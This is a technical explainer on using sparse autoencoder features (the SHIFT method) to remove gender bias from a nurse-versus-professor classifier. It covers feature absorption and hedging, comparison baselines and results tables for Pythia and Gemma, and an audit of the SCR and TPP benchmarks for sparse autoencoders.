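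A feature that detects gender may also contribute little to a biased decision. Shan and Mueller's *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* compared selecting features by their effect on biased outputs with selecting them by correlation. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the features selected by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise demographics from names. Someone who removes every gender-related feature may therefore remove more than is needed to reduce the bias. This matters little for a classifier with a single task, but more for a general model that sometimes needs the information.

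### How a readable feature can mislead

The passages that activate a feature most may not show weaker activations that affect the classifier more. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on "nurse" and 1 on "she" and "her", and a biography contains "nurse" once and the pronouns ten times. The classifier averages activations over all tokens, so the pronouns contribute more to the average than "nurse" does, by a ratio of 10 to 8. But every top passage is about nurses, so both a person and a language model would probably keep the feature. Looking at passages from the whole range of activations would reveal that it also responds to gendered pronouns.

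Longer descriptions do not necessarily help. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites evidence that giving a language model more context can make its explanations vaguer. Liu and Deng also object that the passages that activate a feature most strongly show when it is active, but not what changes in the model when the feature is removed.

Another problem is *feature splitting*, in which an SAE represents one concept with many narrow features. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* quotes a nurse's biography that contains "she" four times, "her" once, "Alison" twice and "mother" once. A large SAE may have a separate feature for each of these words, and each layer and sublayer of the model has its own SAE. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia, 10 came from the SAE on the initial token vectors and the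 other 45 came from SAEs later in the model.

When a concept is split across many features, it is easy to miss some of them. If a feature for "Alison" is active in only one biography in a hundred and changes the loss by 2 there, its average effect is 0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.1 used for the Pythia circuit, so no inspector would see the feature. Hundreds of such features could together reveal gender in many biographies.

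A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature represents instead, a problem called *feature absorption*. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature that seems to track US cities but is inactive on New York and Detroit, which have their own features. An inspector might similarly ablate a feature for female names without realising that it never activates on "Alison".

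The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose an activation contains one unit each of "female name" and "Alison", in directions at right angles. Using two separate features means a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a total of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the SAE lowers its penalty by putting both meanings into the "Alison" feature. The "female name" feature then switches off whenever the "Alison" feature is active, so ablating it doesn't remove the "female name" information carried by the "Alison" feature.

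### When a feature blends gender with occupation

Absorption occurs when the SAE has a feature for each concept. If the SAE has too few features, it can mix a concept that has no feature of its own into the feature for a related concept. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*. The reconstruction term of the loss causes hedging, and the concepts only need to be correlated for it to happen.

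Their simplest case has one feature and two concepts, the second of which occurs only together with the first. Let the concepts be female-related language, in direction $(1, 0)$, and nursing, in direction $(0, 1)$. Following one of their settings, 30% of passages contain only the first, 10% contain both and the rest contain neither. The table compares a feature that represents only female-related language with one that includes some nursing:

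| Passage | Share | Squared error, direction $(1, 0)$ | Squared error, direction $(0.96, 0.28)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-related language only | 30% | 0 | 0.078 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 0.462 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The blended feature reconstructs the first kind of passage slightly worse and the second much better, so its average error is 30% lower. The sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because adding nursing to the feature does not make it active on more passages.

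An inspector would see mostly female-related words and ablate the feature. Setting it to zero in this example changes the nursing part of the activation as follows:

| Biography | Nursing signal before | Nursing signal after |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 1 | 0.92 |
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.65 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 |
| Female professor | 0 | −0.27 |

After the edit, the nursing signal is 0.27 lower for women than for men in the same profession. A classifier that relies on this signal would have a new gender bias, opposite to the stereotype.

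In Chanin and colleagues' experiments with two concepts and a single feature, the feature learned only one concept when the two were independent. When the second concept was present 20% of the time with the first and 10% of the time without it, the feature mixed the two under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When the concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty did not help. A feature for male pronouns could therefore include a small amount of "not nursing".

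Hedging matters most when gender and occupation occur together in the SAE's training text. The labels in the ambiguous set cannot distinguish gender from occupation, so SHIFT depends on the SAE to separate them. But the SAE learns from general text, where female pronouns also appear more often with nursing than with engineering. The correlation that misleads the classifier can therefore also keep the SAE from separating the two, and an inspector can only choose among the features the SAE provides.

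Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unmodified copy. If the old features had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new features take over the blended parts. They subtracted the shift expected from noise. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536. Marks and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma, so some hedging is likely in both. But the measure is an average over all features, so it does not show how much information about occupation any particular gender feature contains.

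Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption. *Matryoshka SAEs*, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by adjusting how much each dictionary counts in the loss, but did not eliminate either problem.

### Explaining features from the model's weights

Liu and Deng propose reading a feature from the model's weights instead of from example passages. An SAE has one direction, $e_i$, that determines when a feature activates, and another, $v_i$, that the feature adds to the reconstruction. They compare each with the model's vocabulary:

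$$s_{\text{in}} = e_i W_E^\top \qquad s_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{norm}(v_i)\,W_U$$

Here $W_E$ holds the initial vector for each token, $W_U$ converts final activations into token scores, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The first result ranks the tokens that tend to activate the feature. The second ranks the tokens the feature promotes, as on Neuronpedia.

In this test, a feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B passed when judged by the tokens they promote, although this share depends on the cutoffs chosen for the test. In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed when judged by the tokens they promote, but many passed when judged by the tokens that activate them. The last layers showed the reverse. The tokens an early feature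 promotes may therefore be a poor guide to its meaning, even if that meaning is clear.

Liu and Deng checked these readings by ablation. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they set semantic features to zero and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. They compared this with the change from ablating a non-semantic feature of matched size at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

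Their classification also agreed with a language model's judgements, with an average kappa of 0.83. That is much higher than the 0.44 for gender, but the question was easier, since the model only had to judge whether a feature's tokens belonged together. The features for "née" and "nurse" could both pass that test, but someone would still have to decide which is relevant to the task.

The weights can also reveal effects of a feature that don't appear in the list of tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng measure how each feature's direction changes the queries and keys in the next attention sublayer, which together determine how much each token attends to the others. A feature that makes later words attend to "she" could spread gender information through a biography without promoting any gendered word.

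## Removing the gender features from a profession classifier

Once the user has decided which features are irrelevant, the remaining steps are mostly mechanical. The user switches off those features, retrains the classifier if necessary, and checks whether it still relies on gender.

### The edit

When Marks and colleagues applied SHIFT to the biographies, they trained each probe in a single pass over the ambiguous set. They rejected 55 of Pythia's 67 influential features and 43 of Gemma's 46. They kept the rest, along with every feature whose effect had been too small to make the list.

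If $R$ is the set of rejected features at one place in the model, the edit replaces the activation $x$ at every token with

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in R} f_i(x)\,v_i$$

The other features and the SAE error stay the same. Later layers then compute from $x'$, so removing an early feature for "she" also weakens any later feature that depends on it.

The edit doesn't use the links between features. The links can help a user work out what a feature does, but they aren't needed once the user has a ranked list and has decided what to do with each feature. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* found that most of the improvement in Pythia comes from ten features on the initial token vectors. These features are all in the same place, so there are no links between them.

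### How to read the scores

All the scores come from the balanced set. Profession accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's profession. Gender accuracy is how often the same answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "female" and "professor" as "male". Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

Profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ are easiest to interpret together. Let $A$ be the classifier's accuracy on people who fit the pattern in the training data, meaning male professors and female nurses. Let $B$ be its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For people who fit the pattern, a correct answer about profession also matches gender. For the others, an answer matches gender only when it is wrong about profession. The four groups are the same size, so

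$$P = \frac{A + B}{2} \qquad G = \frac{A + (1 - B)}{2}$$

Solving for the two group accuracies gives

$$A = P + G - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad B = P - G + \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad A - B = 2\left(G - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The unedited Pythia classifier scored 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender. It therefore got the profession right for 99.3% of the people who fit the pattern and 24.5% of those who did not. This gap of 74.8 percentage points is twice the amount by which its gender accuracy exceeded 50%.

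The goal for gender accuracy is therefore 50%, where the classifier does equally well on both kinds of people. A score of 0% would be as bad as 100%, because the classifier would be right about every male nurse and female professor and wrong about everyone else. A score of 50% is not enough on its own, because a classifier that always answered "professor" would also get 50% on gender, but only 50% on profession and 0% on its worst group.

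### The results

The table gives all of Marks and colleagues' results, in percent. The comparisons in the lower rows are explained below.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
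| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons picked with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features picked with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |

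In Pythia, ablation alone cut the gap between the two kinds of people from 74.8 points to 8. Retraining then halved the gap to 4 and raised profession accuracy to 93.1%, practically the same as training on balanced data. The worst group was still 2.9 points behind. The table has no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably not meaningful.

In Gemma, ablation alone brought gender accuracy close to 50%, but profession accuracy reached only 76.0%. The formulas give an average accuracy of 74.5% on male nurses and female professors. The worst group, at 50.0%, must be one of these two, because if it were male professors or female nurses, the other group in that pair would need an accuracy of 105%. Accuracy was therefore 99% on either male nurses or female professors, and 50% on the other group.

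A likely cause is that the edit leaves the probe's weights and constant term unchanged. Suppose female-related features added 4 to the "nurse" score for women's biographies and nothing for men's, and the probe had learned a constant of −2 to put the dividing line halfway between them. With those features removed, every biography starts at −2, so the probe classifies a nurse of either gender as a professor if the biography contains only moderate evidence of nursing.

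Retraining can move the dividing line, and it raised Gemma's profession accuracy to 95.0%. The edited activations must therefore still have contained plenty of information about profession. Because only three features were left on Gemma's list, much of that information probably came from features the search had not listed.

### What the comparisons rule out

Ablating 55 random features had almost no effect, so the number of features removed does not by itself explain the improvement. This control is weak, though, because many of the random features were probably inactive on most biographies. In the Pythia SAEs, only 12% to 45% of the features activate even once in a batch of 512 tokens. The control does not rule out that ablating any 55 *influential* features would help.

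Ablating a random 55 of the 67 features would not settle this either, because about 45 of them would come from the 55 that were gender-related or otherwise irrelevant. Ablating all 67 would be more informative, since it would show how much the 12 retained features contribute, but the table does not include that result.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether neurons could replace features. They could not judge the neurons by hand, so they used the balanced set to find the ones that contributed most to gender accuracy, and fixed 55 of them in Pythia and 43 in Gemma at their average values. Even with this information, which SHIFT does not use, the Pythia classifier still matched gender 73.2% of the time, and the Gemma classifier got worse. The neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession, so ablating them removed both signals. These neurons were coordinates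 of the residual stream and of the sublayers' outputs, so the result does not apply to neurons inside the MLP.

Applying the same selection method to features tests how good the human choices were. For Pythia, the features picked with balanced labels gave the same profession accuracy as the hand-picked ones and a lower worst-group accuracy. For Gemma, they did somewhat better than the hand-picked features on both measures. Marks and colleagues conclude that the human choices were optimal or close to it.

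However, the two selections could not have differed much. Any two sets of 55 features from a list of 67 share at least 43, and any two sets of 43 from a list of 46 share at least 40. The similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that people can pick the right features, and a list with more relevant features would be a harder test.

### The concept bottleneck

*Concept bottleneck probing* is the only competing method in the table that, like SHIFT, needs no balanced labels. The user writes down words related to the task. Marks and colleagues chose 20, including "nurse", "hospital", "triage", "professor", "tenure" and "dissertation", and none of them refers to gender. The model turns each word into a vector, and subtracting the average of the 20 vectors makes them less alike. If $c_i$ is the resulting vector for word $i$ and $x$ is a biography's averaged activation, the method replaces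 $x$ with 20 numbers:

$$z_i = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert c_i \rVert}$$

A new probe then learns to predict profession from these 20 similarities, using the ambiguous set as training data. It can use only the information about the biography that the similarities capture.

Gender can still affect the result if a word's vector encodes it. In ordinary text, "nurse" appears more often with female pronouns than "professor" does, so a woman's biography may be slightly more similar to the vector for "nurse" whatever her job is. This may be why the Pythia version still had a gender accuracy of 60.1%.

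The bottleneck's probe is trained after the unwanted information has been reduced, so it is fairer to compare the bottleneck with SHIFT after retraining than with ablation alone. In Gemma, the bottleneck reached 90.2% on profession, compared with 95.0% for retrained SHIFT and 76.0% for ablation alone. In Pythia, retrained SHIFT was ahead of the bottleneck by 9.8 points.

The two methods also require different things from the user. For the bottleneck, the user must be able to list the relevant concepts before looking inside the model. This is easy when classifying nurses and professors but harder when judging whether an answer is honest. For SHIFT, the user needs a set of trained SAEs, but only has to recognise whether a feature is relevant when they see it.

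### Why retraining need not bring the bias back

Retraining the probe on the ambiguous set can reduce its reliance on gender, even though every professor in the set is still a man, because the probe now receives edited activations. A probe can learn to use gender only if its inputs vary with gender, and the ablation removes most of that variation. Marks and colleagues retrained only the probe, so training could not change the language model to restore it.

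A toy case shows how much gender information can remain before this fails. Describe each biography by two numbers, a profession signal of strength $p$, positive for nurses, and a gender signal of strength $g$, positive for women. In the ambiguous set, every nurse is $(p, g)$ and every professor is $(-p, -g)$. All the examples lie on one line, so a logistic regression that starts from zero learns weights proportional to $(p, g)$. A male nurse is $(p, -g)$, and his score for "nurse" is proportional to

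$$p^2 - g^2$$

The classifier labels the male nurse correctly only if the profession signal is stronger than the gender signal. Suppose $p = 1$ and $g = 2$ before the edit, so the original weights are $(1, 2)$. The table shows his score when the edit leaves different amounts of the gender signal, with the profession weight scaled to 1 throughout. A positive score means "nurse".

| Gender signal left | Score with the old weights | Score after retraining |
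|---|---|---|
| 2 (no edit) | −3 | −3 |
| 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.44 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a gender signal of 0.6 left, retraining corrects the answer because the new probe gives less weight to the weakened signal. This fits the Pythia result, where gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0% after retraining, but in Gemma it rose slightly, from 51.5% to 52.4%. With 1.2 left, gender is still the stronger signal, and the retrained probe still misclassifies the male nurse.

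Gender information can remain after the edit in features the search missed, features nobody could interpret, and the SAE errors. The bias could also return if the user retrained the language model together with the probe, because the earlier layers could learn to pass on gender in another way.

A more common approach is to retrain only the final classifier on balanced data, leaving the activations unchanged. *BiasFlow* (2026), a study of classifiers that rely on unintended signals, points out that the underlying network can still encode the unwanted attribute even if the classifier no longer uses it. A new classifier trained on the same activations could learn to use the attribute again.

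SHIFT changes the activations themselves, so retraining a probe on the ambiguous set partly tests whether the change removed enough of the gender signal. Gender still predicts every label in that set, so a new probe would probably use any strong gender signal that remained. The low gender accuracies after retraining suggest that little easily usable signal was left. A probe trained directly to predict gender would be a stricter test.

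### SAEs trained on similar text

The quality of the edit depends on whether the SAEs have features for the unwanted signal. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to improve the features for a chosen subject by training existing SAEs a little further on relevant text. For the biographies, they used five examples as a search query and retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, about 0.4% of the amount used to train the original SAEs. They then trained all of Pythia's SAEs on this text for one pass.

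The table compares these *specialised SAEs* with the general ones. The compressed versions start from only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 features, to simulate an SAE that lacks many of the relevant ones.

| SAEs used for the edit | Retrained? | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| General | Yes | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | No | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
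| Specialised | Yes | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| General, compressed | No | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| General, compressed | Yes | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, compressed | No | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| Specialised, compressed | Yes | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

Before retraining, the specialised SAEs raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the gain to additional features for pronouns, names and professions. At a low activation threshold, 908 specialised features were active, compared with 602 general ones. The new features also accounted for some of the effect that the general SAEs had left in their errors.

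Some of the gain may come from how they selected the features. They used the balanced set to rank features by their effect on gender accuracy, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on separate development data. Their scores for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by choosing features by hand, without balanced labels, so the two sets of results may differ in selection method as well as in SAEs. The advantage nearly disappears after retraining, with worst-group scores of 89.5% and 89.0%.

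Retraining failed with the compressed general SAEs. Gender accuracy was 68.2% after ablation and 68.8% after retraining, so the gap between the two kinds of people stayed at about 37 points. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.6% to 57.1%, still far below the level reached with full-size SAEs. Training these SAEs further on the retrieved text fixed most of this without enlarging the dictionary beyond 4,096 features. For an edit like this one, a small SAE trained on relevant text may be nearly as useful as a much larger general one.

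### Larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and extended it to Gemma-2-9B, which has about three and a half times as many parameters. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds features without measuring or estimating indirect effects. Their scores for SHIFT on Pythia are identical to the originals, so only the Gemma results add new evidence.

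| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, ablation only | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
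| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 50.2 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

The main result was replicated in both models. Ablation brought gender accuracy close to 50% but left profession accuracy below 80%, and retraining then raised profession accuracy to about the level of a classifier trained on balanced data. The smaller model also had the same uneven errors as the original experiment, with accuracies of 43.7% and 98.7% on the two groups that go against the gender-profession pattern. The 9B model's errors were more evenly spread, with 67.9% accuracy on its worst group.

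The two experiments also show roughly how much worst-group scores vary. Marks and colleagues reported a worst-group score of 18.2% for the unedited classifier on Gemma-2-2B, and Yin and colleagues reported 4.1%, although their profession accuracies differed by only 1.9 points.

CircuitLasso ranks features using a sparse linear classifier. It averages each feature's activation over a biography and fits a weight $w_i$ for each feature by minimising the prediction loss plus $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$. The penalty drives most of the weights close to zero, and a person then reviews the features with the largest weights and rejects those related to gender. All the features come from a single layer, so this version has no circuit. The classifier takes the features as input instead of the reconstructed activation, so gender information in the SAE error never reaches it.

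It also found the features faster on Gemma-2-9B, in 107 seconds compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent reading them. Its accuracy was at least as good, which suggests that even the causal ranking is optional for this task. A large weight shows only that a feature helps predict the label, but a linear classifier applied directly to the features has no later layers that could change their effect.

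The concept bottleneck also did better on the larger model. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 1.3 points behind retrained SHIFT in profession accuracy and 1.2 points ahead in worst-group accuracy, and it didn't require SAEs or anyone to inspect features. SHIFT therefore had little advantage left at this size on a task where the user can list the relevant concepts in advance.

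## Testing an edit against simpler methods and benchmarks

Removing gender from the biography classifier may be too easy a task to show that SAEs are useful. A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, made this objection and supported it with experiments on Pythia-70M. It argues that an SAE whose features detected only individual words would still have done well.

### Solving the task word by word

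The post reports repeating the edit twice, first with only the ten features on the initial token vectors, where the model has not yet combined any words, and then with only the other 45. It also reports a separate test without an SAE, in which pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies and an ordinary probe was trained on the remaining text. The table compares these results with the original ones, in percent.

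| Change | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| All 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 word-level features ablated | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 ablated | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 ablated, probe retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

Ablating all 55 features raises profession accuracy by 26.6 points, and ablating only the ten word-level features raises it by 23.7. Ablating only the other 45 raises it by about 22 points, so ablating either group must remove much of the same information. Later features also carry gender information, but leaving them in place would reduce the gain by only about three points.

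Karvonen and colleagues had already seen this pattern when they compared SAEs at different places in Pythia. The SAE on the initial token vectors gave 86%, and all 16 SAEs together gave 88%. A single newer SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, reached 90% in the residual stream of layer 4.

Deleting words matched retrained SHIFT only when the probe was on layer 1. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting words scored 6.6 points lower. Choosing the layer by its score on the balanced set would also require labels that SHIFT does not use.

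Word deletion works because the classifier averages activations over all tokens. Just after the embedding layer, each token's vector depends only on which token it is. Suppose word $w$ has the vector $e_w$ and occurs $n_w$ times in a biography of $n$ tokens. A probe with weights $P$ and constant $c$ then gives the score

$$P \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_w n_w e_w\Big) + c = \sum_w \frac{n_w}{n}\,(P \cdot e_w) + c$$

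The probe is a word-counting classifier, in which each word contributes a fixed amount and word order makes no difference. It is much like the simple classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues used in 2019. In the post's experiment with a different language model, such a probe reached 92.7% on the balanced set after being trained on the ambiguous set with the gendered words deleted.

This is compatible with De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that gender remains predictable after scrubbing. As the toy case in the previous section showed, some gender signal can remain without causing errors, as long as the profession signal is stronger. Nurses and professors use very different vocabulary, so deleting the most obvious gendered words is probably enough here, though it might not be for two similar professions.

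The post concludes that the biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. According to the post, the evidence for SHIFT would be more convincing if the method improved a classifier that depends on something the model works out from many words, such as a probe for deception.

Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem and which words reveal it, whereas SHIFT does not. On this task, though, a person could discover the problem without an SAE by training a word-counting classifier and reading the words with the largest weights. They could then reject "she" just as an inspector rejects a feature in SHIFT. SAEs would have a clearer advantage if the unwanted signal were something like tone or dialect, which no short list of words captures.

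*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for word-level signals. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a test a program can run, such as whether the text contains "never". The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, which shows whether the classifier's answer depends on that pattern.

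On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, tests confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for the classifier BERT but only six for RoBERTa. On a sentiment task, the classifier relied on none of the patterns found in the data, and correcting for them did not help. A correlation in the training data therefore does not show that a classifier uses it.

This method would still have trouble with the ambiguous set. Before rewriting any texts, Ravuru and Srivastava check how the classifier labels examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label it usually goes with. For "she", these would be biographies of professors that contain the word, and the ambiguous set has very few because all its professors are male.

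### From SHIFT to a benchmark

SHIFT has also become a way to compare SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE has separate features for gender and profession, ablating a few gender features should repair a biased probe without damaging its use of profession. Their measure, now called *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR), is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

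Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without the correlation. For the original Pythia edit, the formula gives

$$\frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = 0.86$$

Ablation thus recovered 86% of the accuracy that the probe had lost by relying on gender. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the edit made the probe worse.

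The benchmark does not retrain the probe, which can make a useful edit look weak. The original Gemma edit would score $(76.0 - 67.7)/(95.0 - 67.7) = 0.30$, although after retraining, that classifier matched one trained on balanced data. SCR also does not measure which people the classifier gets wrong. In Pythia, the features picked by people and those picked with balanced labels would both score 0.86, but worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with the first set and 62.9% with the second.

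*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes SCR among eight measures applied to more than 200 SAEs. Its version of SCR uses four pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the unwanted signal. It also uses four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the review's positive or negative sentiment as the unwanted signal.

In this version, a probe trained on the unwanted signal selects the features to ablate, and no person or language model reads them. The number of features is fixed at between 5 and 500, and the main results use 20. SCR therefore measures whether a small group of features holds most of a known signal, not whether an inspector could discover a signal that nobody had named.

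A high score may reflect the removal of profession rather than gender. In the 2024 experiments, the biased probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. On nurses and professors, for example, the probe's predictions matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. That left little room to improve profession accuracy, so Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession features and measured how well the probe then predicted gender.

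SCR needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide. *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) needs only one set of classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The user trains a probe for each class, finds the features that contribute most to each probe, and ablates one class's features at a time. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the features for class $i$. Written so that higher is better, the score is

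$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If ablating each class's features lowers the accuracy of its own probe by 25 points and that of the other probes by 2 points on average, the score is $0.25 - 0.02 = 0.23$. If the SAE mixed the professions together, all the probes would lose about the same amount of accuracy and the score would be near zero.

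In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that an SAE with random, untrained weights scored fairly well on TPP. They attribute this to the roughly 9,000 features active on each token, far more than the 2,304 numbers in Gemma's stream. With so many random directions to choose from, ablating those that happen to align with a probe can remove part of what the probe uses, even if none of them represents a concept.

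SAEBench nevertheless gave researchers a common standard. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, had the best SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B despite reconstructing activations slightly less well than some others. Most other types scored worse on SCR as their dictionaries grew. Later work uses SCR scores as evidence for new training methods, as *Aligned Training* (2026) does on Pythia-160M.

### Do the scores track the quality of an SAE?

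*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), an audit, recommends against using either SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Chanin had contributed to SAEBench.

Benchmark scores can be noisy. Chanin scored the same Gemma SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by more than about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be distinguishable from chance at the 95% level. With 10 features ablated, SCR averaged 0.174 and the threshold was 0.031. With 50 features ablated, TPP averaged 0.094 and the threshold was 0.083, so one SAE would need nearly twice the score of another for a single comparison to distinguish them.

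SCR and TPP scores can also fall as an SAE is trained for longer. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and measured the trend in their scores after the first 100 million. With 50 or more features ablated, both scores fell in all four SAEs. With only 10 ablated, SCR fell in two, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Taken at face value, these declines would mean that the extra training made the SAEs worse.

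In the 2024 experiments, scores rose with training, but mostly early. On average, SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million of 200 million tokens. The two findings are compatible if SCR rises quickly at first and then levels off or declines. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports almost no change in one comparison, with SCR scores of 0.099 after 5 million tokens and 0.100 after 500 million.

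Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so falling scores alone don't prove that a benchmark is wrong. Chanin trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known directions, and measured each SAE's quality as the average similarity between its features and the true directions they match best. The table gives the rank correlation between this quality and each benchmark score across 35 SAEs. For a good benchmark, the correlation should be close to +1.

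| Score | 10 features ablated | 100 ablated | 500 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common concepts | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare concepts | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

Each SAE had only 4,096 features, so Chanin assumed that it would learn the most common concepts but not the rare ones. TPP tracked quality better on the rare concepts than on the common ones, even though it should not track quality on concepts that the SAE does not represent.

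SCR measures SAE quality moderately well when few features are ablated, but it tends to rank worse SAEs higher when many are. A likely reason is that a good SAE stores the unwanted concept in one or two features, so when 500 are ablated, most of the rest represent other things and removing them does damage. A poor SAE spreads the concept over many features, so ablating more of them helps. This may also explain why a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even with only 10 features ablated.

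The moderate correlation at 10 features is not dependable either. On three variants of the synthetic data, with five trained SAEs each, it ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma's activations from three random starts, a different SAE had the best SCR score each time.

Researchers who choose between SAE training methods based on small differences in SCR may therefore be choosing by chance, or even favouring the worse method. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) still uses both SCR and TPP to study how SAE features change when models train on their own output.

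The audit matters less for judging whether a particular edit worked. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier still relies on gender can measure its accuracy on male nurses and female professors without ranking SAEs. The gain in worst-group accuracy in the Pythia experiment therefore doesn't depend on whether SCR can rank the SAEs used there.

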